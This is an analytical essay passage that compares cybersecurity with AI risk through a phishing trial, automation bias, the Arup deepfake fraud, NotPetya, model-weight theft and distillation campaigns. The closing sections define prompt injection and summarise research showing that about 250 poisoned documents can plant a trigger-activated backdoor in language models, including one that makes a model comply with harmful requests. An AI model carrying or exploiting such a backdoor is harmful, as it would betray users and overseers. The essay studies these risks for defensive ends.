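The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but almost 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. About 10 per cent of employees failed in the first month, and 56 per cent had failed at least once by the eighth. The effect of an email's content may help explain why officials in 2000 thought that awareness had protected their staff, since an unexpected love letter from a colleague is easier to distrust than a notice about vacation. The officials also had no control group.

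UC San Diego Health also required a general security course every year. Employees who had just taken it were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months before. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so this does not prove the course was useless, but one would expect a useful lesson to work best while it is fresh.

The results were weak partly because few people did the training. Only those who clicked saw a training page, and more than half of the visits lasted 10 seconds or less. People completed 24 per cent of the sessions. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail later than those who had left one unfinished, but people who finish a security exercise may be more careful to begin with. With the plain pages, each additional completed session was associated with an 18.5 per cent *higher* likelihood of failing,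 perhaps because only people who kept clicking could complete several.

The trial was limited to one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. It also did not test whether trained staff reported suspicious emails sooner, which could help a security team protect everyone else. But Ho and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit from such training.

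They conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures, such as a physical security key that an employee needs in addition to a password, or a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website. These work even when the employee is tired or in a hurry, because they don't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong.

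### Over-reliance on AI

Many plans for safe AI depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and it names "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as a danger. In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, McNamara doubts that such oversight is realistic in many workplaces. McNamara, a nurse practitioner for 20 years who also looks for intruders in computer networks for the US Army, has seen AI recommendations in clinics become so routine that staff treated them as decisions.

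McNamara sees the same pattern in security teams, and cites a 2024 survey in which 62 per cent of security alerts went ignored and analysts became 40 per cent less accurate after long shifts. The analyst who skips most alerts and the nurse who accepts every recommendation both lack the time to check, although the analyst seems to trust the machine too little and the nurse too much. McNamara's article is an opinion piece based largely on experience, so it is better evidence of how over-reliance comes about than of how common it is.

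The hospital model misses 5 per cent of collapsed lungs. Suppose a radiologist working alone also misses 5 per cent, and that the two make unrelated mistakes. If the radiologist reads every scan as carefully as when working alone, both will miss only one collapsed lung in 400. If the radiologist always accepts the model's all-clear, they will miss one in 20, and the human check will add nothing. If the radiologist reads half of the scans carefully and accepts the model's all-clear on the rest, they will miss about one in 38. The hospital's written procedure, which says that a radiologist reviews every scan, would be the same in all three cases.

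The hospital could measure over-reliance by borrowing the method of the phishing trial. It could slip old scans with known diagnoses into the queue, attach a false all-clear to some of them, and hide the model's output from a randomly chosen control group of radiologists. If the radiologists who saw the false all-clear missed more collapsed lungs than the control group, the difference would measure over-reliance. The control group would be essential because some scans, like some phishing emails, are harder than others.

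### Unapproved tools and a fake finance chief

The "shadow AI" that participants raised at NIST's workshop seems to be common. Verizon found that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. That figure includes approved use, but 67 per cent of the people using AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts. Unapproved AI use had also become the third most common non-malicious insider action that data-protection software detected. Employees sent source code to outside AI services more often than any other kind of data, and 3.2 per cent of the violations involved research or technical documents.

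Adams and Sasse's explanation fits this well. A clerk who pastes a patient's letter into a public chatbot probably wants to finish the letter, much as the employee with the password on a note wanted to log in. If so, a ban will work badly unless the hospital also provides an approved tool that does the job. Although the tool is new, security teams are familiar with the information at risk and the motive for breaking the rule.

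AI has also made it easier to impersonate people. According to the Hong Kong Government, an employee in Hong Kong received an email in January 2024 that seemed to come from the chief financial officer of the company's British head office and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had fabricated the conference in advance with deepfake technology, which imitates real people's faces and voices. The company was Arup, an engineering and design firm. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee set aside some initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transactions.

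Arup told reporters that nobody had compromised its internal systems, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Under Verizon's definition, the fraud would count as a breach only if the criminals also obtained data. Yet the obvious safeguards are old ones from banking and security, such as calling the finance chief back on a known number or requiring a second person to approve large payments. These would work however good the video was, whereas training employees to spot fake faces will become less useful as the fakes improve.

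Fraud involving AI deepfakes was still rare in 2024. The Hong Kong Government told legislators that police had received three reports of it between January and November. The effect of AI on ordinary phishing is harder to see. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people who had misused its models for hacking, and phishing made up 44 per cent of the techniques they had sought help with for getting into systems. But phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16 per cent, and Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not be fooling more employees. The evidence for this is weak, because a constant share of a growing number of breaches is still an increase, and the data end before the far more capable models of 2026.

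### People who never touch the system

Critics can accept that people matter in both fields but argue that people are mostly a way into the system in cybersecurity, while in AI they are often the ones harmed. A lender's model can unfairly turn down applicants from one neighbourhood without any intrusion or any employee being tricked. Training the applicants could not have prevented this, because they never used the model.

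Defenders can answer that breaches also harm people who never touched the system. Ho and colleagues cite US government figures showing that more than 725 large healthcare breaches exposed over 133 million health records in 2023. The patients had no more control over the hospital's computers than the loan applicants had over the lender's model. But a hospital can protect its patients from thieves without knowing anything about them, because the same safeguards cover every record, whereas protecting them from a biased model requires finding out who they are and how the model treats each group.

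It also has to decide what fair treatment means. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 collapsed lungs in one and 10 in the other. The model detects 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs in each group and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy patients, so its error rates are equal. But about 68 per cent of its alarms are correct in the first group and only about 16 per cent in the second, so patients in the second group who trigger an alarm are much more likely to undergo needless tests. Someone has to decide whether that difference is acceptable. Security teams make hard choices too, but they seldom have to decide what counts as a harm.

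The distinction between sociotechnical AI and technical cybersecurity is wrong about causes, because tired people, badly designed rules and slow organisations contributed to attacks and accidents long before companies used chatbots. It is partly right about who is harmed and how to detect the harm. For example, a framework that treated people only as possible weak points would miss harm to loan applicants.

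The safeguards also differ. Security teams can often take the decision away from the person who might get it wrong. For example, a password manager can distinguish a genuine website from a fake one. The hospital has no comparable tool for detecting when its model has misread a scan. If it had one, it would use that tool to make the diagnosis. It can require radiologists to record their own reading before they see the model's, but this takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save and still depends on their attention. The phishing trial gives reason to rely on that attention less than many AI policies do.

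## NotPetya and systemic catastrophe

On 27 June 2017, malicious software later named NotPetya wrecked tens of thousands of computers at the shipping company Maersk. Nobody there had to fall for a trick, because the software came in through an update to a tax program, and security teams normally want staff to install updates promptly. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries.

NotPetya is the best evidence defenders of the analogy have that cybersecurity has faced systemic risk for years. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through shared dependencies and harms many organisations at once. Critics of the analogy tend to treat cyber incidents as local and limited, and AI risk as systemic and possibly catastrophic.

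### An update to a tax program

The Ukrainian software firm Intellect Service made the program, M.E.Doc. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), reports that about a million businesses in Ukraine, 80 per cent of the total, paid their taxes with it. Intruders reportedly stole an employee's password and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid backdoors in M.E.Doc's updates.

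Merck, an American drug company that used M.E.Doc in Ukraine, later investigated the attack, and the New Jersey Appellate Division quoted the company's findings in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). The intruders had reached the vendor's update system before 14 April 2017. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for new versions and downloaded the altered ones automatically. Until late June the intruders could explore their victims' networks, and they disguised their traffic as routine update checks.

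On 27 June they released NotPetya, which spread on its own. It used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret for five years, until someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had already issued a fix for newer versions of Windows. In May an attack called WannaCry had used the same flaw and caused about $4 billion in losses, but millions of computers still lacked the fix. NotPetya could also collect passwords from one computer and use them to log in to others, so even a fully updated computer was at risk if it shared a network with one that lacked the fix.

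About 10,000 of Merck's computers were infected within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. Each displayed a ransom demand for the key to its encrypted files, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. But Steinberg and colleagues say the attackers meant to destroy the data, and no payment could recover it.

Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been hit too. In October 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges, which remain unproven, against six Russian military intelligence officers (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

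### One surviving copy in Ghana

Maersk accounted for nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, and it had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. NotPetya spread from that computer through Maersk's global network because the company had not divided the network into separate parts. IT executives had warned about this, and the company had planned and budgeted for a redesign. Steinberg and colleagues report that nobody carried out the redesign because it did not count towards the IT executives' pay.

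Cranes stopped at 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the whole network, which was far too long because NotPetya could infect 10,000 machines in 90 seconds. The affected ports did not operate for days, and then employees went back to paper records and took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail.

The recovery team found backups of most servers, but not of the roughly 150 domain controllers, which map the network and determine who can use what. Maersk had set these up to restore one another, and NotPetya had hit them together. The setup relied on their failures being unrelated, an assumption some simple risk models also make about the steps of an attack.

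One controller survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken the office offline before NotPetya struck. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee took the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in 10 days, though full recovery took nearly two months.

### The cost

Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* put NotPetya's effect on the company's profits at $250 million to $300 million, a little under 1 per cent of that year's revenue. Some Maersk staff reportedly thought the figure was too low.

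The usual figure for Merck's losses from NotPetya is $870 million, which may be the sum of four amounts in Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators. Merck reported $260 million in lost sales in 2017, $285 million in expenses after some insurance payments, and an expected $200 million in lost sales in 2018. The shutdown also contributed to a shortage of its vaccine Gardasil 9, and Merck borrowed doses from a US government stockpile, which reduced its 2017 sales by another $125 million. Adding these amounts mixes expenses with lost sales, and a company that loses a sale also saves some of the cost of making the product.

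A White House assessment put the total damage at $10 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative could account for about $4.9 billion from public reports. It assumed that large companies that published no figure had lost little, since they would probably have had to disclose a serious loss. That is reasonable for listed companies, but less so for small Ukrainian businesses. The published figures also conflict. FedEx put the cost to its subsidiary TNT Express at $400 million, whereas the Irregular Warfare Initiative gives $1 billion. US prosecutors said that a large drug manufacturer, a Pennsylvania hospital group and TNT had together lost nearly $1 billion. The White House figure is therefore best treated as a rough guide, and most estimates of cybercrime losses are unreliable for the same reasons.

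It may also leave out many bystanders. The head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers delayed at Maersk's ports lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody repaid. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced the damage from the companies that NotPetya hit to their customers and found that this spread amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more.

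Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, had no evident part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. It lost its radiology, cardiology and surgery systems for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. Staff could not look up patients' histories or laboratory records. A hospital that had rehearsed sorting its X-ray queue by hand, in line with the CSF's Respond function, would have coped better, but its work would still have been disrupted that week because of a tax program it had probably never heard of.

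### Merck and its insurers

Merck had 26 "all risks" property insurance policies, which covered damage to computer data. They provided up to $1.75 billion after a $150 million deductible. In August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay. The policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and the insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will.

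A trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021, and the New Jersey Appellate Division did the same in May 2023. By then many insurers had settled, but eight were still contesting about $700 million. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action. NotPetya had reached Merck through a civilian company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers, so the exclusion did not apply, whether or not a government was responsible. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

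One of the older cases they discussed involved a milk-processing plant near Saigon that burned down during the Vietnam War after a flare from an aircraft landed on it. The insurer did not have to pay. The plant was as much a bystander as Merck, but the flare came from a military operation.

The judges also quoted an earlier New Jersey ruling, which explained that insurers exclude war because its dangers are too hard to evaluate for them to set a fair premium. Critics make much the same argument about the gravest AI risks, and by 2018 insurers had a strong interest in making it about some cyberattacks.

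New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The appeal ruling may not protect future victims for long, because it holds insurers to their old wording but doesn't stop them from selling narrower policies. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) warned the firm's clients to watch insurers' proposed changes to their war exclusions next.

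### Losses that arrive together

Insurers have good reason to avoid covering attacks like NotPetya, even when the average loss is affordable. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never face more than 20. Now suppose all the companies use the same software, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that one attack hits them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but on average one year in 100 brings $10 billion in claims and the others bring none. An insurer that charged $100 million a year would probably go bankrupt when the attack came.

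Past records are little help with such risks. If ordinary incidents cost an economy $1 billion a year and a $10 billion attack comes once every five years, the rare attack causes two-thirds of all losses. But an analyst looking at the past year would see no sign of it in four years out of five.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that has argued for government support for cyber insurers, puts the world's cyber insurance premiums at over $14 billion a year. Another attack as costly as NotPetya would use up most of that. Banham (2023) reports that the US Congress's auditors cited scenarios in which a single severe incident cost between $2.8 billion and $1 trillion. The largest figure is more than 350 times the smallest, so cybersecurity specialists are also far from agreeing on how bad their worst case could be.

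In its 2022 report *Cyber Insurance*, GAO found that both private insurance and the government's terrorism insurance programme were limited in their ability to cover systemic cyber incidents. Private insurers had been taking steps to reduce what they might owe after such an incident, according to a passage quoted in *Cyber Insurance, TRIP Might Fall Short in Infrastructure Attacks*. GAO recommended that two federal agencies assess whether the government should step in.

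NotPetya is strong evidence against the idea that cyber risk is local and bounded. Companies depended on the same software, M.E.Doc and Windows. Bystanders bore some of the losses, one day did more damage than years of ordinary incidents, and insurers became less willing to cover the worst cases. People who worry about systemic AI risk describe a similar pattern. If 400 hospitals bought the same diagnostic model, for instance, they would all miss the same collapsed lungs, and none could discover the fault by comparing its results with another's.

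### What the CSF said about suppliers

The CSF was three years old when NotPetya struck. Its first version already included separating parts of a network where appropriate and keeping and testing backups. Whether or not Maersk's managers had read it, they knew about the weakness in their network and had a budget to fix it. Better advice would not have helped much, because the people who had to follow it had little reason to do so.

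Advice on suppliers was thinner. Version 1.0 mentioned supply chains only briefly, and NIST listed them as a subject for further work. Version 1.1, published in April 2018, added a supply-chain category to the Identify function. Its five outcomes say that an organisation should agree on a process for managing the risk, identify and rank its suppliers, put security requirements in their contracts, check that they comply, and plan and test its incident response with them. NIST had included the category in a draft in January 2017, before NotPetya, so the attack did not prompt the addition.

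Version 2.0, published in 2024, moved the category to Govern, which made it a matter for senior management, and expanded it to ten outcomes. The additions include investigating suppliers before signing a contract and planning for what happens after the relationship ends.

A customer pursuing these outcomes might have discovered Intellect Service's neglected server by asking the right questions. But a company that ranks its suppliers by importance would probably have put a local tax program near the bottom. Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. Businesses in Ukraine needed a way to file their taxes, and one customer among a million could not easily have made the vendor change its practices. It was safer to assume that any supplier might fail and to isolate the computer in Odessa from the rest of the network, as version 1.0 had in effect recommended.

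### Costs that fall on others

The supplier outcomes do much more to protect an organisation from other people's mistakes than to protect other people from its own. Voluntary frameworks are poor at handling externalities, the costs that one party's decisions impose on others.

Suppose a shipping company has a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $300 million and its customers and their suppliers another $900 million. Dividing its network would prevent the attack and would cost $10 million a year. The company would save an expected $6 million a year (2 per cent of $300 million), so it decides against the work. But the expected saving for everyone together is $24 million a year (2 per cent of $1.2 billion), so the work is well worth doing. The managers have applied the CSF correctly by identifying the risk, estimating it accurately and comparing it with the risk they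 are willing to bear, but their decision is still wrong for everyone else.

The company does bear some of these costs. Maersk compensated customers for lost and damaged cargo, and at least one reportedly received a seven-figure cheque. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected customers became more likely to leave suppliers hit by NotPetya and find new ones. Under version 2.0 of the CSF, an organisation should also understand which of its services outsiders depend on. That may make managers more aware of the truckers at the port gate, but it gives them no reason to spend $10 million on the truckers' behalf.

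The mismatch is greatest when a small company can do great harm. A software firm worth $10 million can lose at most $10 million before going bankrupt. If its neglected server leads to $10 billion of damage, it bears a thousandth of the cost, so fear of its own losses will never make it as careful as its customers' customers would like.

The AI RMF partly corrects this. NIST's list of possible harms includes damage to people, society and interconnected systems such as supply chains and global finance, so an organisation that follows the framework has to consider harm to outsiders. The framework also covers risks from other companies' data, software and pre-trained models. But the organisation still sets its own risk tolerance and pays for its own precautions, so the incentive problem remains. If a model caused $10 trillion of harm and its developer was worth $100 billion, the developer could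 lose at most 1 per cent of the cost of that harm.

Like the CSF, voluntary AI frameworks do not make organizations pay for the harm they cause others, which usually requires legal liability, compulsory insurance or regulation. Anyone who cites NotPetya to show that AI and cyber risk are alike should therefore also accept that an AI framework modeled on the CSF will have the same weakness.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

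Systemic exposure does not always end in disaster. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws together called PHP2Shell. According to The Next Web that month, researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. An attacker could use the flaws to run programs on someone else's web server. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) explains that they could affect sites built with WordPress, Drupal or Joomla because they were in PHP itself.

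Technical details leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies had seen attempts to use the flaws before the fixes were released. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to a TechTarget postmortem in December.

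Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, traced the worldwide rush to update that the flaws set off. Many site owners did not need to act. In *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, Stewart (2026) told WordPress.com customers on the day of the release that the service had already protected them all. By 26 October attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

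No report of mass exploitation seems to have appeared by early December either, although more flaws have come to light. Two days after the emergency release, PHP's developers warned of another flaw that affected only certain set-ups (The Hacker News, *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk*, 2026). A month later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described a related weakness. Quiet break-ins can take months to discover, so it is too early to be sure that the damage was small.

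The episode complicates the case against shared dependencies. When a flaw in PHP exposes much of the web, a hosting company can protect all its customers at once. Automatic updates, which delivered NotPetya to Merck in 2017, probably protected many small websites in 2026. An organisation that delayed every update for fear of another compromise like M.E.Doc's would be exposed to known flaws, which are a much more common danger.

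PHP also raises the reverse of the problem of costs to others, because most of the benefit of securing it goes to people other than whoever pays. Suppose a thorough audit of the language costs $2 million and saves each of a million site owners $20. Together they gain $20 million, but no owner would pay $2 million to save $20, and each can hope that somebody else will. A hospital can use the CSF to find out which of its websites use PHP and to update them quickly, but the CSF has no way to make anyone pay for the audit. AI makes such audits cheaper, but it also makes it cheaper for attackers to search for flaws.

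### Likeness of structure and likeness of scale

Critics can accept all this and still argue that NotPetya was too small to be a model for systemic catastrophe. The world produced roughly $80 trillion in goods and services in 2017, so $10 billion in damage equaled a little over an hour of output. Maersk's revenue grew that year. Merck told investors that the combined impact of cyberattacks, including NotPetya, on its operations and finances had "not been material to date". This is consistent with Woods and Böhme's finding that even extreme cyber losses are not exceptional.

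NotPetya seems to have killed nobody. The New Jersey Appellate Division noted that there was no evidence of injury or death, though such evidence would be unlikely to emerge in a dispute over property insurance, and prosecutors said that the failures at Heritage Valley had threatened public health. Still, any harm to patients was far smaller than the harm some people fear from AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

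Defenders can reply that NotPetya was not the worst possible cyberattack. The Russian officers charged over it are also accused of attacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine, and the auditors' worst scenario was 100 times as costly. But even a loss of $1 trillion is less than 1 per cent of annual world output. Cyberattacks can cause extreme losses, but this does not show that those losses are as extreme as the ones feared from advanced AI. Even if a few rare events do most of the damage in both fields, methods that work for cyber risk may not be adequate for much larger losses from AI.

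The difference in scale matters most for recovery. Everyone who recovered from NotPetya relied on something the malware had not reached. Maersk had the server in Ghana, outside consultants and its employees' Gmail accounts, and Merck had the government's vaccine stockpile. The affected customers in *Pirates without Borders* coped partly by borrowing from banks. Extinction would leave no outside resources to draw on, and neither would a permanent loss of control over AI systems if it went far enough. Two of the CSF's six functions, Respond and Recover, require that somebody is left to carry them out.

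The structural similarity is still useful below that level. An AI company can find out which of its customers rely on one model, just as Maersk could have found out what its Odessa computer was connected to. The company can release a new version to a few customers first, so that a fault does not reach everyone on the same day. A hospital can keep a way of working without the model. These precautions would limit a systemic AI failure about as well as they limit a cyberattack, if the failure leaves time to act.

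The risks a company imposes on others are a much more serious problem when nobody could recover from the harm. A shipping company that accepts too much risk can at least compensate some of the people it harms and change its practices, as Maersk did when it approved almost every security measure its IT staff asked for. An AI developer that misjudged the chance of an irreversible catastrophe could do neither. NIST advises developers to stop safely when risks are unacceptable, including when catastrophic risks are present, but it leaves them to judge whether that is the case.

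## Model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection

The theft of an AI model is another irreversible harm, though usually a far smaller one than a catastrophe. Once a thief has copied the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, the developer cannot retrieve the copy. But a security programme ought to be well suited to preventing the theft, since there is an attacker, a target and a secret to keep. Data poisoning and prompt injection also look like familiar security problems. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the material an AI system reads, which makes the system follow the attacker's instructions. If cybersecurity's controls failed against attacks like these, it would be hard to argue that they work for AI at all.

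NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies such attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage in a system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST has added an index of attacks on agents and is taking comments until 18 December 2026. It intends the draft as a common language for later standards and practice guides, which would help a hospital and its vendor mean the same thing by "poisoning" in a contract.

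The stage at which an attack happens largely determines who can prevent it. Poisoning happens while a developer is collecting data or training a model, so a hospital that buys the finished model is too late to prevent it. Prompt injection happens while the hospital is using the model, and the hospital's own rules about what the model may do can limit the harm. Theft can happen wherever someone keeps a copy of the weights.

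### Stealing the weights

Much of the current thinking about protecting model weights goes back to a report by RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six national security officials. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways an attacker could reach the weights and defined five levels of security. The attackers they considered range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations.

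Security specialists will recognise most of the routes. They fall into nine categories, starting with running unauthorised code and using compromised credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a digest by the law firm Hogan Lovells. RAND generally included a route only if it could find a successful real attack on some digital system, or if several experts testified to attacks that had never become public. It also included routes that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, several of them specific to AI. The list therefore rests largely on what attackers had already done to other computers, which supports the analogy.

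Model theft is a breach of confidentiality. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who obtains a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Running it is cheap by comparison. RAND cites an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

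Model weights are in one respect easier to guard than patient records, because a leading model takes up terabytes. If a developer capped the data leaving its servers at one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, but only 10 seconds to copy a list of 100,000 patients with 100 characters on each. The cap would still allow about 330 answers of 500 words every second. But a popular service might need to send 30,000 such answers a second, or about 90 megabytes, and at that rate a thief could copy the whole model in around six hours. A developer with many customers would therefore have to cap each machine separately, or check the content of outgoing data as well as the amount.

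Ordinary access control also works well here, because many people use a model but few need to read the file that contains its weights. RAND recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which let staff and programs use the weights without being able to extract them. RAND drew on the CSF and on ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques, but arranged its own list differently to concentrate on theft.

Several problems remain even if a developer does all this. Customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so the developer cannot simply disconnect it. SecurityWeek reported that RAND did not expect current methods to be enough for complex future models that have to interact with the internet. A developer also cannot recover from a theft the way a hospital recovers from ransomware. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly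 leaked.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this developers have adopted, partly because developers cannot safely publish everything about their defences. In July 2026 RAND extended its scheme to the know-how behind the models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which identifies 44 routes of attack, again in nine categories, and defines five more security levels. RAND says that the measures at the lower levels are close to industry practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". It does not say this of the higher levels, which are meant to defend against the most capable attackers.

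Know-how also lacks the protection that model weights get from their size. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an engineer can reveal some of it in a short conversation. Companies have long had this problem with trade secrets and have found no technical control that prevents people from disclosing them in conversation.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so those weights don't need to be kept secret. A hospital that runs such a model still has to protect the model's integrity by checking that the file it downloaded is genuine and that nobody has changed it since.

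### Imitating a model through its public interface

A competitor can also acquire much of a model's ability by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is usually the stronger one. Distillation is legitimate and common, and AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's model without permission.

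In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

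By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, it produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one exchange per account every 100 seconds. A programmer with a busy AI agent could easily exceed that rate, so individual accounts may not have looked suspicious.

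Access control is much less useful against imitation than against theft. It can stop a stranger from opening the file of weights, but a public interface exists to answer strangers who pay. None of these exchanges revealed the weights, so an auditor who checked only whether the file was still secret would have found nothing wrong. The companies broke rules about who may have an account, but banning accounts achieved little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

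Some laboratories did not need their own accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them through intermediary services. A developer cannot prevent such purchases by refusing service to the buyer.

Confidentiality in the ordinary sense did suffer in two ways. Anthropic tries to hide Claude's detailed internal reasoning from customers, but several laboratories extracted some of it. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the replies as its own model's work. Some of the requests contained sensitive data. Even a hospital that chose its AI supplier carefully could have had its letters sent to a company it had no contract with.

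Developers have had to look for patterns across many accounts instead, as banks do to find fraud in payments that look normal individually. Anthropic says the signs are a huge volume of requests in a few areas, a very repetitive structure, and content that would be especially valuable for training. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them all at once, and it can ask users to prove their identity. It also gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, which would be more useful to a rival.

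Three US agencies now treat the distillation of AI models as a cybersecurity matter. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, five of which are also among Anthropic's seven, and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They recommended that AI companies detect unusual use, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful.

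Altering answers is risky because honest customers can look like distillers. A hospital that asks a model the same question about 50,000 old X-ray reports sends many repetitive requests on one subject. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95 per cent of distillers but also flags 1 per cent of honest customers, more than 90 per cent of the flagged accounts will belong to honest customers. A customer whose account is blocked knows it and can complain, but a hospital that receives subtly worse answers may rely on them, and the security measure would then have made the model less safe to use.

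Not everyone accepts that these campaigns were attacks. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between fraud and standard industry practice is in dispute. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later named. Anthropic also has its own interests, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Distillation is legal and ordinary, so its use proves little either way. Stolen payment cards and false identities are stronger evidence of wrongdoing, and security teams know that part of the problem best.

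### A few hundred poisoned documents

Companies that train language models collect much of the text from the public web, where strangers can change it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, poisoning would become less practical as models grew.

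Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, designed to create a "backdoor", a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

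The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the larger proportion of clean data.

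They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that a trigger made it comply. The second result is more worrying than a model that sometimes writes gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance.

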